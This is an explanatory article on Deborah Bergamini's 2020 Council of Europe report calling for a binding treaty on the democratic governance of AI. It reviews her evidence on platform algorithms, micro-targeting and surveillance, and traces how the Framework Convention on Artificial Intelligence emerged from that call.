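# Deborah Bergamini's Council of Europe reports on the democratic governance of AI

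## Deborah Bergamini and the October 2020 package of AI reports

Deborah Bergamini is an Italian member of parliament for Forza Italia, the centre-right party of the late Silvio Berlusconi. She has written two reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, with 46 member states (47 in 2020). PACE consists of members of the national parliaments and can press governments to act, but it cannot make law.

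In *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), Bergamini argued that AI threatens democratic institutions and that companies' own ethical codes cannot contain the threat. She wanted a binding treaty. Her second report led the Assembly in June 2026 to ask states to consider a moratorium on "super AI", its term for AI that surpasses human abilities.

Before entering politics, Bergamini worked as a journalist for Bloomberg and as a strategic marketing manager at RAI, Italy's public broadcaster, according to the OECD's *Deborah Bergamini*, a biography she supplied. The Watcher Post, an Italian news site, adds that she was a communications consultant to Berlusconi. She was Forza Italia's spokesperson in June 2016, when The Worldfolio interviewed her for *Italy as a potential non-permanent member of the US Security Council* (2016). She has also been vice-chair of the Italian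 Chamber's committee on transport and telecommunications.

She has sat in the Assembly since September 2008, with one long break from March 2021 to January 2023, according to the list of mandates in PACE's *Ms Deborah BERGAMINI (Italy, EPP/CD)*. She chaired the sub-committee on media and the information society from 2012 to 2014. She also chaired the North-South Centre, a Council of Europe body in Lisbon, from 2009 to 2013, according to FJ Awards' *Deborah Bergamini*. She is now a vice-chair of the Assembly's centre-right group, the European People's Party. Since January 2026 she has also been second vice-chair of the Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy, for which she wrote both AI reports. In her *Declaration of interests*, Bergamini lists an unpaid seat in 2025 on the advisory board of the Bloomberg Leaders Circle and states that she has no conflict of interest as rapporteur on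 AI.

Large platforms concern Bergamini more than most issues in this field. In January 2021, three months after the vote on her first report, she told the Assembly that Twitter's closure of President Trump's account had shown how much of a public function the "digital giants" now exercise. She objected that democratic governance of the internet did not yet exist, and said she was not defending how Trump used social networks. PACE's *Ms Deborah BERGAMINI* reproduces part of the speech.

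### How the Assembly made the report

Any Assembly member can propose a report by drafting a text of up to 300 words and winning the support of either a committee or 20 members from five national delegations. According to PACE's *Members' Handbook* (2026), the Bureau, which co-ordinates the Assembly's work, then decides whether the question merits a report. If the Bureau decides in favour and the Assembly agrees, a committee appoints a member as rapporteur to write the report with the secretariat's help and present it in debate.

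The Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy put forward the motion itself, on 9 April 2019. The Assembly referred it back to the committee three days later, and the committee appointed Bergamini on 25 June. The motion already contained the main conclusion, that AI needed regulating. In it, the committee objected to the concentration of power in a few companies beyond democratic oversight and called for national and international regulatory frameworks. The inquiry then mostly added reasons and detail to that view.

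The committee heard three experts on 2 October 2019, and PACE's *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019) summarises what they said. Birgit Schippers, a politics lecturer from Belfast, warned that AI can be highly unjust to people from vulnerable communities. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, wanted to move "from discourse to regulation" and thought the clauses some states had adopted on automated decisions were too weak. Yannick Meneceur, a Council of Europe official, was less alarmed and described an "internet democracy" in which the network mobilises and co-ordinates society. The final text repeats, in nearly the same words, Schippers's warning and Bergamini's description that day of digital authoritarianism as "a new social order competing with democracy".

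In January 2020 the committee also met Dario Fumagalli, a legal expert on privacy. In May and June Bergamini spoke by video to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and to three policy staff from Facebook's Brussels office. The talks covered the ethical use of AI, the role of algorithms on social media and the case for regulation. Bergamini doesn't report Facebook's answers, which would have been useful because she goes on to criticise its algorithms more closely than any other company's. The people she lists as having spoken to were academics, officials, legal and policy experts, and company representatives, and none was an engineer or computer scientist.

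A finished report consists of draft texts, which are the only part members vote on, and an explanatory memorandum, which sets out the reasoning on the rapporteur's own authority. Draft texts can be resolutions, which state the Assembly's own view, or recommendations, which make proposals to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body of foreign ministers or their deputies. PACE's *Assembly public documents* explains these distinctions. Bergamini's report contained one resolution and one recommendation. The Assembly endorsed her conclusions but did not vote on the memorandum, which contains nearly all her evidence about elections, platforms and surveillance.

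Her committee approved the drafts, and the report came out on 24 September 2020. The full Assembly could normally have debated it in Strasbourg in October, but a video meeting of the Standing Committee replaced that session, as PACE's *Standing Committee (12, 13, 22 and 23 October 2020)* (2020) records. Every Assembly member could speak, but only the Standing Committee's members, about 60 people or roughly a tenth of the Assembly, could vote. On 22 October they adopted her resolution unanimously, according to PACE's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*. The Standing Committee includes the chairs of the political groups and national delegations, so a unanimous vote there means support across parties and countries. The final version, PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), or Resolution 2341, follows her committee's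 draft paragraph by paragraph, with changes only in wording.

A resolution does not bind governments. A recommendation does slightly more, because the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has to reply to it. A recommendation also needs a two-thirds majority, while a resolution needs only a simple one, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2012 overview from a network of parliamentary technology offices. The Committee took eighteen months to reply to the recommendation on health care, another subject of the October debates. In that reply, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), the ministers agreed with the Assembly's general aims, reported that a new committee was already working on a legal instrument for AI, and explained that health issues as such had fallen outside its predecessor's mandate. They encouraged states to give the Assembly's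 other proposals "due consideration" and cautioned that "disproportionately strict regulations" should not put European organisations at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere.

### The seven reports of 22 October 2020

The Assembly adopted seven AI reports that day. The official programme lists seven AI documents under 22 October, and Lacroix (2020), in *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, names the six others that Assembly committees were drafting alongside his. Cabrera Blázquez (2020), in *Parliamentary Assembly*, a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, lists the same seven subjects. Leblanc, in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, an article for the news service Agence Europe, counted five, leaving out discrimination and brain-computer interfaces. The package came to thirteen adopted texts: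 seven recommendations and six resolutions, since the health report had no resolution.

The agenda that ALDE (2020), the Assembly's liberal group, circulated to its speakers divided the reports between two joint debates. Bergamini's shared the morning with two others:

- **Policing and criminal justice.** Boriss Cilevičs, a Latvian member of the socialist group, was rapporteur. One worry was that police officers and judges would defer to systems whose source code a private supplier keeps secret. In PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2020), the Assembly called for national laws on such systems, a register of every AI application in public use, and effective judicial review.
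- **Discrimination.** Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian from the same group, was rapporteur. PACE asked states to revise their anti-discrimination laws so that they cover harm from AI and do not leave victims with a disproportionate burden of proof. It also wanted governments to notify parliament before they deploy the technology.

The other four came in the afternoon:

- **Brain-computer interfaces.** Olivier Becht, a French liberal, wrote about devices that connect the brain directly to computers. In PACE's *The brain-computer interface* (2020), the Assembly asked states to consider new "neurorights", such as mental privacy and cognitive liberty. It proposed that the ministers look at protecting them through a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights.
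- **Labour markets.** Schennach (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and labour markets*, argued that the effects of AI on work will depend on the values behind it and on how states regulate it. Schennach is an Austrian socialist. PACE called for human oversight of decisions about workers, and for studies of a guaranteed basic income and a "robot tax".
- **Health care.** Sayek Böke (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a report by a Turkish member of the socialist group, warned that medical AI was spreading faster than the law could follow. PACE wanted trained health professionals to validate every AI-enabled decision in professional care.
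- **Autonomous vehicles.** Ziya Altunyaldiz, a Turkish member outside the political groups, dealt with the "responsibility gap" that opens when an automated system is driving as designed and no human is liable for an offence. In PACE's *Legal aspects of “autonomous” vehicles* (2020), the Assembly asked states to regulate the criminal, civil and human rights consequences, and asked the responsible United Nations working party for a human rights impact assessment.

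The committees behind the seven reports worked in parallel and started at different times, so the other six did not derive from Bergamini's. The labour report dates back to January 2019, Bergamini's and Lacroix's to the same day in April, and the health report to June. The reports are connected by the law they ask for. In Bergamini's resolution, the Assembly called for one binding instrument to cover AI across all fields, with "sectoral legal instruments" to complement it where necessary. The other reports contain candidates for these sectoral instruments, of which the neurorights protocol is the most developed.

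She was also not alone in asking for a treaty. In September 2019, the Council of Europe had already set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In its recommendations on policing, discrimination and autonomous vehicles, the Assembly only asked the ministers to bear the human rights risks in mind when considering such a framework. It made the same request in its recommendation on brain-computer interfaces and added the protocol. In its labour recommendation, however, the Assembly asked the ministers to "launch the preparation" of a comprehensive instrument, and in its health recommendation it asked them to instruct CAHAI to prepare one. Both requests are, if anything, blunter than Bergamini's request that the ministers express support for drafting a binding instrument. Her report is distinctive for its detail, as only her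 resolution contains a long list of what the treaty should do, including create an independent body to oversee compliance.

### The shared appendix

The rapporteurs also had a common text to work from. Bergamini attached an appendix to her report that describes AI and sets out ethical principles for it, and she stated that the appendix should apply to all Assembly reports on AI. Lacroix attached an appendix to his report for the same purpose.

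The appendix first states that AI has no universally accepted definition. It then gives a working description of AI as computer-based systems that take in data from their environment and process it with statistical algorithms to reach predetermined goals. People may write the rules in those algorithms, or the computer may derive them by analysing very large datasets, which is machine learning. The results can be hard for anyone to interpret, hence the term "black box".

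The appendix then sorts AI into three classes by the range of what it can do. Narrow AI performs a single, defined task, and in 2020 the appendix put every existing system in this class, including facial recognition and medical diagnosis. That classification is now out of date, since a single language model can write, translate and program. Artificial general intelligence would perform all the functions of the human brain and "still lies in the future". Artificial super-intelligence would exceed the brain's capabilities. The appendix gives this last class only one sentence, but Bergamini returned to it in 2026.

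Lacroix saw that any such definition is difficult to get right, since one that is too broad would cover every word processor, and one that lists only current techniques would soon be outdated because the field changes faster than legislation. He proposed regulating systems according to what they do, and above all covering automated decisions about people.

The ethical part of the appendix has five principles:

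- **Transparency:** a person can understand how a system works and how it produces its results.
- **Justice and fairness:** the system does not discriminate, and the people it affects can challenge the outcome and obtain redress.
- **Responsibility:** a human being answers, legally too, for any decision that affects individual rights and freedoms.
- **Safety and security:** the system is robust, resists outside interference and does not perform unintended actions.
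- **Privacy:** the system respects binding data protection law, namely the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the Council of Europe's own data protection convention, where they apply.

Developers should build these in from the start, with a human rights impact assessment, and the safeguards should be stricter where the possible harm is greater. The appendix accepts "voluntary internal charters" for the lowest-risk uses and requires binding law for the highest-risk ones. This is milder than Bergamini's resolution, in which the Assembly called self-regulation "inadequate and insufficient" with no exception for low-risk uses.

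The reports shared the principles less fully than the plan suggests. The same five headings appear in the resolutions on democracy, policing and discrimination, the three subjects of the morning debate. The resolution on brain-computer interfaces has seven principles of its own, and the texts on labour, health and vehicles refer to ethical standards in general terms. Democracy is not one of the five principles. The appendix mentions it only as a "wider ethical concern", alongside solidarity and sustainability, because the five principles concern an AI system and its immediate context. A recommendation algorithm could be transparent, fair, secure and respectful of privacy and still help to polarise an electorate. Bergamini therefore had to make the case about democracy separately, in the body of her report.

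## How the 2020 report says AI endangers democracy

In her explanatory memorandum, Bergamini writes that a democracy needs informed citizens who talk through their differences, institutions those citizens trust, and checks on concentrated power. She argues that AI can weaken all of these, and that it does so in democracies already in crisis.

Bergamini says her analysis draws largely on two studies. One is by Kevin Körner, an analyst at Deutsche Bank's research arm, whose paper also appeared in German as Körner (2019), *Digitalpolitik*. The other is Muller (2020), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, a legal study for CAHAI. The memorandum repeats several of their sentences almost word for word but omits some of their reservations. The English extracts in Democracy Digest's *Digital politics* show that Körner wrote of "mounting anecdotal evidence" and of technology "possibly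 contributing" to populism and polarisation. Bergamini drops "anecdotal" and "possibly".

She also changes Körner's "digital technology" to "AI-based technology". This matters because some of what he describes, such as the theft and publication of campaign documents, doesn't require AI. The Assembly is more careful on this point in the resolution than she is in the memorandum, saying that AI "reportedly" disrupts democracy and has "seemingly" amplified misinformation.

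### Feeds and echo chambers

No one can read everything on a social network, so an algorithm predicts what each user will respond to and ranks posts accordingly. Bergamini calls such systems "content-shaping" algorithms and gives Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's recommendations as examples. Because platforms make their money from advertising, she assumes that the algorithm will promote a false post as readily as a true one if it keeps people on the site. Users then see more and more of what they already agree with, which she and others call an echo chamber. Public debate suffers because people with different views no longer meet to look for common solutions.

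Her only figure for this, from Facebook's own research, is that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. She gives no date or country for it. The figure comes from a 2016 internal presentation, which Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made public in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. The presentation's named author, Facebook researcher Monica Lee, had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a few hyperactive users had outsized influence in them.

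The 64% figure is good evidence that Facebook helped extremist groups grow in 2016, but weak evidence about echo chambers in general. It is a share of joins, so it doesn't measure how many people joined, how many would have found the groups anyway, or whether membership changed anyone's views. It also concerns group recommendations, a different product from the News Feed that Bergamini is discussing. Other employees told the two reporters that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups, while a spokeswoman said Facebook was "not the same company" as in 2016. According to Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*, the company later announced that its recommendation tools would stop suggesting political groups.

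The same article contains better evidence for her argument, but she doesn't use it. In 2018, Facebook's executives saw a slide warning that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The article also contains evidence against her argument. Decades of surveys show that Americans were growing more divided well before social media existed, and Facebook's data scientists found that some groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together.

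More recent survey answers don't fit the idea of a sealed bubble very well either. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), a poll of 3,010 adults in ten countries, 57% felt that algorithms show them what is popular rather than what they really like. Two thirds feared that algorithms would leave most people consuming much the same culture. These are impressions, and people may misjudge their own feeds. Still, the evidence supports Bergamini's narrower claim, that ranking for engagement can spread divisive material, much better than her claim that AI polarises whole societies by isolating citizens.

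Bergamini's criticisms of the platforms are also in tension, because they call for both more and fewer removals. In her conclusions she blames platforms for letting hate speech and violent content spread, but much earlier in the memorandum she accuses them of "automated censorship" of views their owners dislike. The two criticisms are compatible if her objection is that private owners make these decisions without answering to anyone, which would fit her later remarks about President Trump's Twitter account. But then she needs a rule for what platforms should remove, and she doesn't offer one.

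### Micro-targeting and the 2016 election

Micro-targeting means sending different political messages to different voters on the basis of their personal data. Bergamini describes software that builds a psychological and behavioural profile of each voter, which a campaign uses to win that person over, turn them against an opponent or reinforce a choice they have already made. Campaigners can also collect reactions in real time and adjust their message. She thinks this becomes dangerous when campaigns exploit people's data to anticipate and influence their opinions, though she accepts that one could see it as ordinary advertising. Muller adds the concern that a candidate can tell different groups different things, which the public never gets to compare.

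Muller cautions that it "remains uncertain exactly how influential" such advertising is. Bergamini leaves out this caution, although her whole argument about manipulation depends on how influential the advertising is.

Bergamini's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that improperly obtained Facebook data about tens of millions of people. Körner reports that it used such data for psychological profiling and micro-targeting before the 2016 US presidential election. Bergamini became less confident about the case over time. In October 2019, she told parliamentarians at the OECD that governments struggle to understand what AI will do to politics, "and yet the Cambridge Analytica case is clear" (Bergamini, 2019). In the memorandum a year later, she called the interference "alleged" and wrote that the firm "was accused" of helping Trump to win.

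The second wording was wiser. On 6 October 2020, twelve days after Bergamini's report came out, the UK Parliament published Denham (2020), *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence*, a letter in which the Information Commissioner, the country's data protection regulator, reported on her three-year investigation. Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* reports her finding that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some initial inquiries. International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes her description of the firm's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology".

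But the letter did not clear the firm. Byline Times (2020) pointed out that its scope was limited, that Facebook users' data had still been used without adequate consent, and that informed critics had never alleged the Brexit link now being dismissed in headlines. Accounts of the letter's findings on the US election conflict. The International Institute of Communications wrote that the regulator had found no evidence of misuse in that election, while MediaPost's *Big Dada* stated that she had not examined the firm's role there. Since the US election is the case Bergamini cites, the letter does less to refute her than it first appears to. It is well established that personal data was misused, but not that this had a decisive effect on voters. Sixteen days after the letter was published, the Assembly voted on a resolution that doesn't mention the firm.

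Bergamini's other example from 2016 is that news aggregators and mainstream media reportedly favoured Hillary Clinton, but editorial bias in a newspaper or on television is not an AI problem. She leaves out the best-documented interference in that election, which Körner covers at some length. The US special counsel, Robert Mueller, found that the Russian government intervened systematically. Russians posing as American activists reached millions of people on social media, and Russian military intelligence hacked and released documents to damage Clinton. This would have been her strongest evidence of foreign interference, though again only part of it relates to AI.

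### Surveillance and self-censorship

AI can also deter people from exercising their freedoms of expression and assembly, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Facial recognition can pick individuals out of a crowd, so demonstrators lose what Bergamini, following Muller, calls "group anonymity", and some people will stay at home. Online, people may avoid expressing certain opinions or reading certain sources if they suspect that an algorithm may one day use their posts or reading habits to judge a job application.

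Bergamini gives no example of this "chilling effect". Muller cites the Hong Kong protesters who wore masks and used lasers against facial recognition cameras. Their example shows that people fear identification, but because they protested anyway, it doesn't show how many others stay away out of that fear. In the 2024 round of the IE University survey, 75% of Europeans surveyed supported the use of AI in police and military operations such as facial recognition, according to Apolitical. This majority support doesn't answer Bergamini's worry, because the right to protest matters most to people in the minority.

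A second danger is that AI predictions can be wrong. Systems that predict behaviour from past data can reproduce past prejudice, and all of them produce some false alarms. Bergamini warns that when authorities act on these predictions, a statistical error can lead to the systematic repression of an ethnic or social group.

Bergamini warns that AI could eventually lead to "digital authoritarianism". A government that combines street cameras, face and voice recognition and large databases can follow individuals, control crowds and predict protests. She doesn't name a country that has built such a system.

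Bergamini was more concrete in April 2020, early in the pandemic. In a statement reproduced in PACE's *COVID-19*, she called AI a powerful tool against outbreaks, though no "silver bullet". She asked governments to limit tracking tools "both in terms of purpose and time" and to scale back any new monitoring powers once the pandemic ended. A parliament or a court can check whether those conditions are met. In the resolution, the Assembly sets no equivalent conditions and asks only for provisions to "limit the risks" of AI that states and companies use to control people.

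Courts had already begun to restrain states under existing law. Muller mentions a Dutch court that found that a law allowing AI to be used to predict benefit fraud breached the right to private life, and a French court that ruled against facial recognition in schools. Bergamini doesn't use these rulings. They suggest that the legal gap is wider for companies than for governments, since the Convention directly binds states but not private firms.

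### The power of the companies

Körner explains how the large technology companies became so strong. They offer free services, collect data about their users, and sell advertisers access to those users' attention. The same data help them train AI systems, which protect their position in existing markets and give them a head start in new ones. When he wrote, Google and Facebook together held 60% of the US digital advertising market.

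Bergamini argues that technology companies used to carry messages between citizens and institutions but now set the political agenda themselves. She says democratic states lose authority if too much political power sits with firms that put shareholders first, and that joint projects between governments and companies in policing, intelligence and border control make it even harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. She had raised the same point at the OECD, where she asked whether private algorithms should carry out public functions at all.

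This is the strongest part of the memorandum because it doesn't depend on disputed claims about psychology. Even if no feed had ever changed a vote, a handful of firms would still decide what millions of people see. Bergamini doesn't show how a large market share becomes political power in any particular case. But the concern persists in *Generative AI and democracy* (2026), a Council of Europe study for its committee on democracy. The study concludes that safe technology is not enough and that the interests of society must outweigh those of a "concentrated handful" of technology companies.

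### Leaving politics to algorithms

Bergamini seems most troubled by the danger that citizens might choose to let AI make their decisions. This was the first example in her OECD speech. She said people already let Google Maps make decisions for them and would soon let a car decide whether to hit a wall or a pedestrian. She wondered what would become of free will, "the core prerequisite for our rights", and whether AI might already be able to decide whom she would vote for. According to PACE's *‘Darker side’ of AI beginning to emerge, warns rapporteur*, she concluded that there could be neither democracy nor justice without human intervention.

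In the memorandum, Bergamini argues that algorithms find correlations in data without understanding causes, whereas political choices rest on interests and values that citizens can dispute. If people come to treat an algorithm's answer as scientific, they stop asking whose interests it serves. Officials who rely on it tend to accept its results with little checking, a habit known as automation bias. When nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision, voters cannot hold anyone to account for it. She calls the result "automated democracy" and insists that people with democratic legitimacy must continue to set political goals.

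To show that the danger is real, Bergamini cites a 2019 survey in which, she says, a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians". The survey, *European Tech Insights 2019*, by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, asked people how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. The question didn't mention politicians, so a person could be in favour while expecting ministers to stay in charge.

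The centre introduced the comparison with politicians in its summary of the results, which described people who "would rather have an AI make policy decisions than politicians". IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, put the comparison in its headline. Bischof then wrote in *A surprising number of people trust AI to make better policy decisions*, an article for the news site Quartz, that a quarter would prefer AI "instead of politicians". Bergamini's sentence is almost identical to his. She also repeats the centre's guess that the answers reflect mistrust of governments, although the question did not test this.

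The number is a bit shaky. The centre polled 2,576 people from a paid online panel. Its results by country range from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands and average 29%, and it doesn't explain why this differs from the headline figure. It did not repeat the question in 2025, when 90% of respondents said they would rather have a human boss who makes mistakes than a flawless AI one. But in 2024, a third of European respondents aged 18 to 34 told the centre they would trust an AI app to vote for them, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. So some Europeans are willing to delegate political choices to AI, though nobody has shown that a quarter want to replace their politicians. Bergamini's argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on the percentage.

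### What AI could do for democracy

Bergamini writes that AI can also make governments more transparent and accountable, help fight corruption, and let citizens follow political processes, take part remotely and send feedback to their representatives. She imagines "electronic agoras" and citizens' assemblies that use AI to deliberate.

Bergamini gives no more evidence for these benefits than for most of the harms. Muller is a little more specific, mentioning translation tools that open up sources in other languages and software that helps agencies detect corruption within the state. Bergamini also expects AI to decentralise information, which is hard to reconcile with the internet she has just described, where a few companies are centralising it. Her answer has to be that the outcome depends on who controls the technology and under what rules, and she builds her case for law on this point.

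### Why ethics codes and fines are not enough

Bergamini finds companies' ethics codes somewhat useful because they provide a common vocabulary, raise awareness of risks and set standards against which others can later judge a company's conduct. But they don't make companies accountable. She cites the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, which says companies are bound by little more than a few statements they wrote themselves. Her example is Google, which published seven AI principles in 2018. It set up an outside ethics board in 2019 and closed it less than two weeks later, after a row over its members. Because Google could close the board at will, the board had no real power to supervise the company.

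The Wall Street Journal article behind her 64% figure contains a stronger example. In 2017 a Facebook team proposed reducing the spread of posts that hyperactive users favoured, because these users were far more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, objected that the change could hurt publishers with enthusiastic followers. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Mark Zuckerberg heard both sides and approved the measure, but with its weighting cut by 80%. Kaplan told them he vetted such proposals to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process, and he may have been right about this one. But the company had identified a problem of public importance, decided how much of it to fix and told the public very little. This illustrates Bergamini's point about self-regulation, which doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

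She then argues that ordinary law enforcement would not be enough either, because penalties come after the damage, which often cannot be undone, and big companies can usually afford them "no matter the amount". She therefore wants an independent oversight body with technical, legal and ethical expertise to act before harm occurs. Without one, she predicts, companies would carry on as before and most states would ignore the problem.

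The point about cost is overstated but has some support. US regulators fined Facebook a record $5 billion in July 2019 for privacy violations that included the Cambridge Analytica affair. That was about 1% of the company's market value, by Körner's figures. The law firm Wiggin notes that the UK regulator also fined Facebook the legal maximum at the time. But a legislature can raise the maximum, and Körner thought the EU's data protection law could cost Facebook billions more.

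Bergamini's point about irreversible damage is much stronger. Cambridge Analytica had stopped trading by the time the UK regulator finished its investigation. Wiggin reports that the regulator would otherwise have considered action over the company's handling of data. Even a fine would not have made it possible to recall the data or rerun an election.

Checks before release would not necessarily have caught these harms. Facebook's researchers discovered the effects of the group recommendations by studying them in use, and an inspector reviewing the design in advance could easily have missed them. A supervisor would also need continuing access to a company's internal research, which Bergamini doesn't ask for. She also doesn't say whether the body she proposes could block a product or only assess it. She wants it to be independent and to "involve all relevant stakeholders", among whom she includes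 the companies themselves.

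## The binding treaty she called for and what became of it

The oversight body was one of several demands that the Assembly adopted in two texts. In the resolution from Bergamini's report, it asked states to work towards a legally binding instrument and described what it should contain. In the recommendation, which Bergamini also drafted, it asked the Committee of Ministers to support such an instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention". The instrument would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address all stakeholders, including companies, and contain mechanisms to make sure it was carried out.

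Much of the list concerns democracy. The Assembly wanted the treaty to promote AI that makes governments more accountable and helps citizens take part in politics. It also wanted protection against election interference, personalised political targeting and the spread of misinformation, and limits on how states and companies use AI to control people. It thought a few companies held too much data and power, so it wanted the treaty to include safeguards against this concentration and place those companies under democratic oversight. It wanted the oversight body to be "proactive" as well as independent.

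Separately, the Assembly wanted social media platforms to reveal more about how their algorithms choose content, give users more control over those algorithms and study their social impact. It also wanted tighter privacy controls and suggested an independent expert body to oversee platforms. It didn't make clear whether these measures belonged in the treaty or in national law.

### From the request to a treaty

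The ministers replied to Bergamini's recommendation in July 2021. They agreed that the democratic governance of AI was "a major concern", but on the treaty they only quoted a decision they had taken in Hamburg on 21 May. That decision gave priority to a legal framework for AI and asked their deputies to focus on a binding instrument with general principles, which further instruments could supplement in particular sectors. The ministers wanted negotiations to start by May 2022. They also wanted the framework to be "conducive to innovation", a condition that appears in neither of Bergamini's texts. They answered the Assembly's main request favourably but did not respond on elections, companies or the oversight body.

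CAHAI, the ministers' study committee, did the preparatory work for the treaty. It adopted its feasibility study in December 2020, two months after the Assembly's vote. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the study from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, summarises its conclusion that existing law neither protected human rights, democracy and the rule of law well enough nor created the right conditions for trustworthy AI. A year after adopting the study, CAHAI produced a list of possible elements for a treaty.

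Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in Rome in April 2022. In June the ministers' deputies instructed it to draft a convention or framework convention that non-European states could join, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that followed the talks. A framework convention sets general obligations and leaves much of the detail to later agreements or national law. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

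Observers were excluded from the drafting group, where states negotiated the wording, and CAIDP and three other organisations protested against this in January 2023. The Assembly's representative, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the socialist group, could not attend the drafting group either. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on which activities the treaty covers, so late that the full committee had no time for meaningful debate.

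CAI finished its draft in March 2024, and the ministers asked the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe for an opinion. Members adopted one on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* (2024). In that opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (Opinion 303, 2024), they welcomed the treaty, criticised its treatment of companies and proposed eleven amendments. The ministers adopted the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for short, on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

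### How much difference the report made

CAHAI already existed a year before the Assembly voted on Bergamini's report, so the report did not start this process. The motion for the report came a few months before CAHAI was created, but there is no sign that it prompted the ministers to act.

Some evidence suggests that the negotiators used her work. In the explanatory report published with the treaty, the drafters list the documents they took into account, with her resolution and recommendation first among the Assembly's texts (Council of Europe, 2024). But they also name the texts from the other six reports of October 2020 and documents from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. In a letter accompanying the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), the ministers' secretary thanked the Assembly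 for its "initiatives and constructive role" but didn't identify anything the Assembly had changed.

The ministers' Hamburg plan resembles her resolution, since both combine one general binding instrument with others for particular sectors. But the ministers may have taken the idea from CAHAI, because the passage they quoted to the Assembly mentions CAHAI's feasibility study and not her report. The treaty also contains all five principles in the Assembly's shared appendix, and Ævarsdóttir matches each to one or more articles. However, governments had already agreed on AI principles at the OECD in 2019, so this match is also weak evidence of the Assembly's influence.

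Opinion 303 is a better test because the Assembly asked for eleven specific changes to a finished draft. The ministers adopted none of them. The rejected changes included mentioning "free and fair elections" in the article on democracy, protecting whistleblowers, listing the powers of national supervisors and giving parliaments a role in follow-up. These requests were fairly modest. Ævarsdóttir had left out the change she wanted most, equal treatment of companies and public bodies, because she thought it unrealistic to reopen that compromise.

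Bergamini's report probably mattered most as a statement of position. It committed the Assembly to supporting a treaty that covered companies, and Ævarsdóttir argued for that position throughout the negotiations. But the Assembly did not win the provisions that went further than governments would accept.

### What the treaty requires

Most articles of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) oblige each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing law already meets these obligations doesn't have to pass anything new. The drafters explain that they intended only to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. They also accept guidance, administrative measures and industry agreements as possible ways to comply.

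Article 5, on democratic processes, comes closest to the main concern of Bergamini's report. Parties must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including judicial independence and the separation of powers. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The wording on opinions covers the manipulation she worried about, at least in principle.

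The article is much less specific than her list. It doesn't mention elections, which appear only in the explanatory report, and it contains no rule on micro-targeting. The drafters say they did not mean to change existing standards on freedom of expression, and give political advertising as an example. Ævarsdóttir objected to the wording "seek to ensure" because the article on human rights requires states to "ensure", and she saw no reason to protect democracy less firmly. The Assembly also regretted that the drafters had not dealt more specifically with the uses of AI that could help democracy, which were a large part of the 2020 resolution.

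**Life cycle and risk.** The treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement, as the Assembly had asked, but exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. This comes close to Bergamini's idea of acting before harm occurs.

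Parties must also "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, complained that the draft contained no "red lines" and no examples of prohibited uses. In Opinion 303, the Assembly wanted parties to be obliged to set up mechanisms for bans or limits. This went further than Bergamini's 2020 resolution, which did not mention bans.

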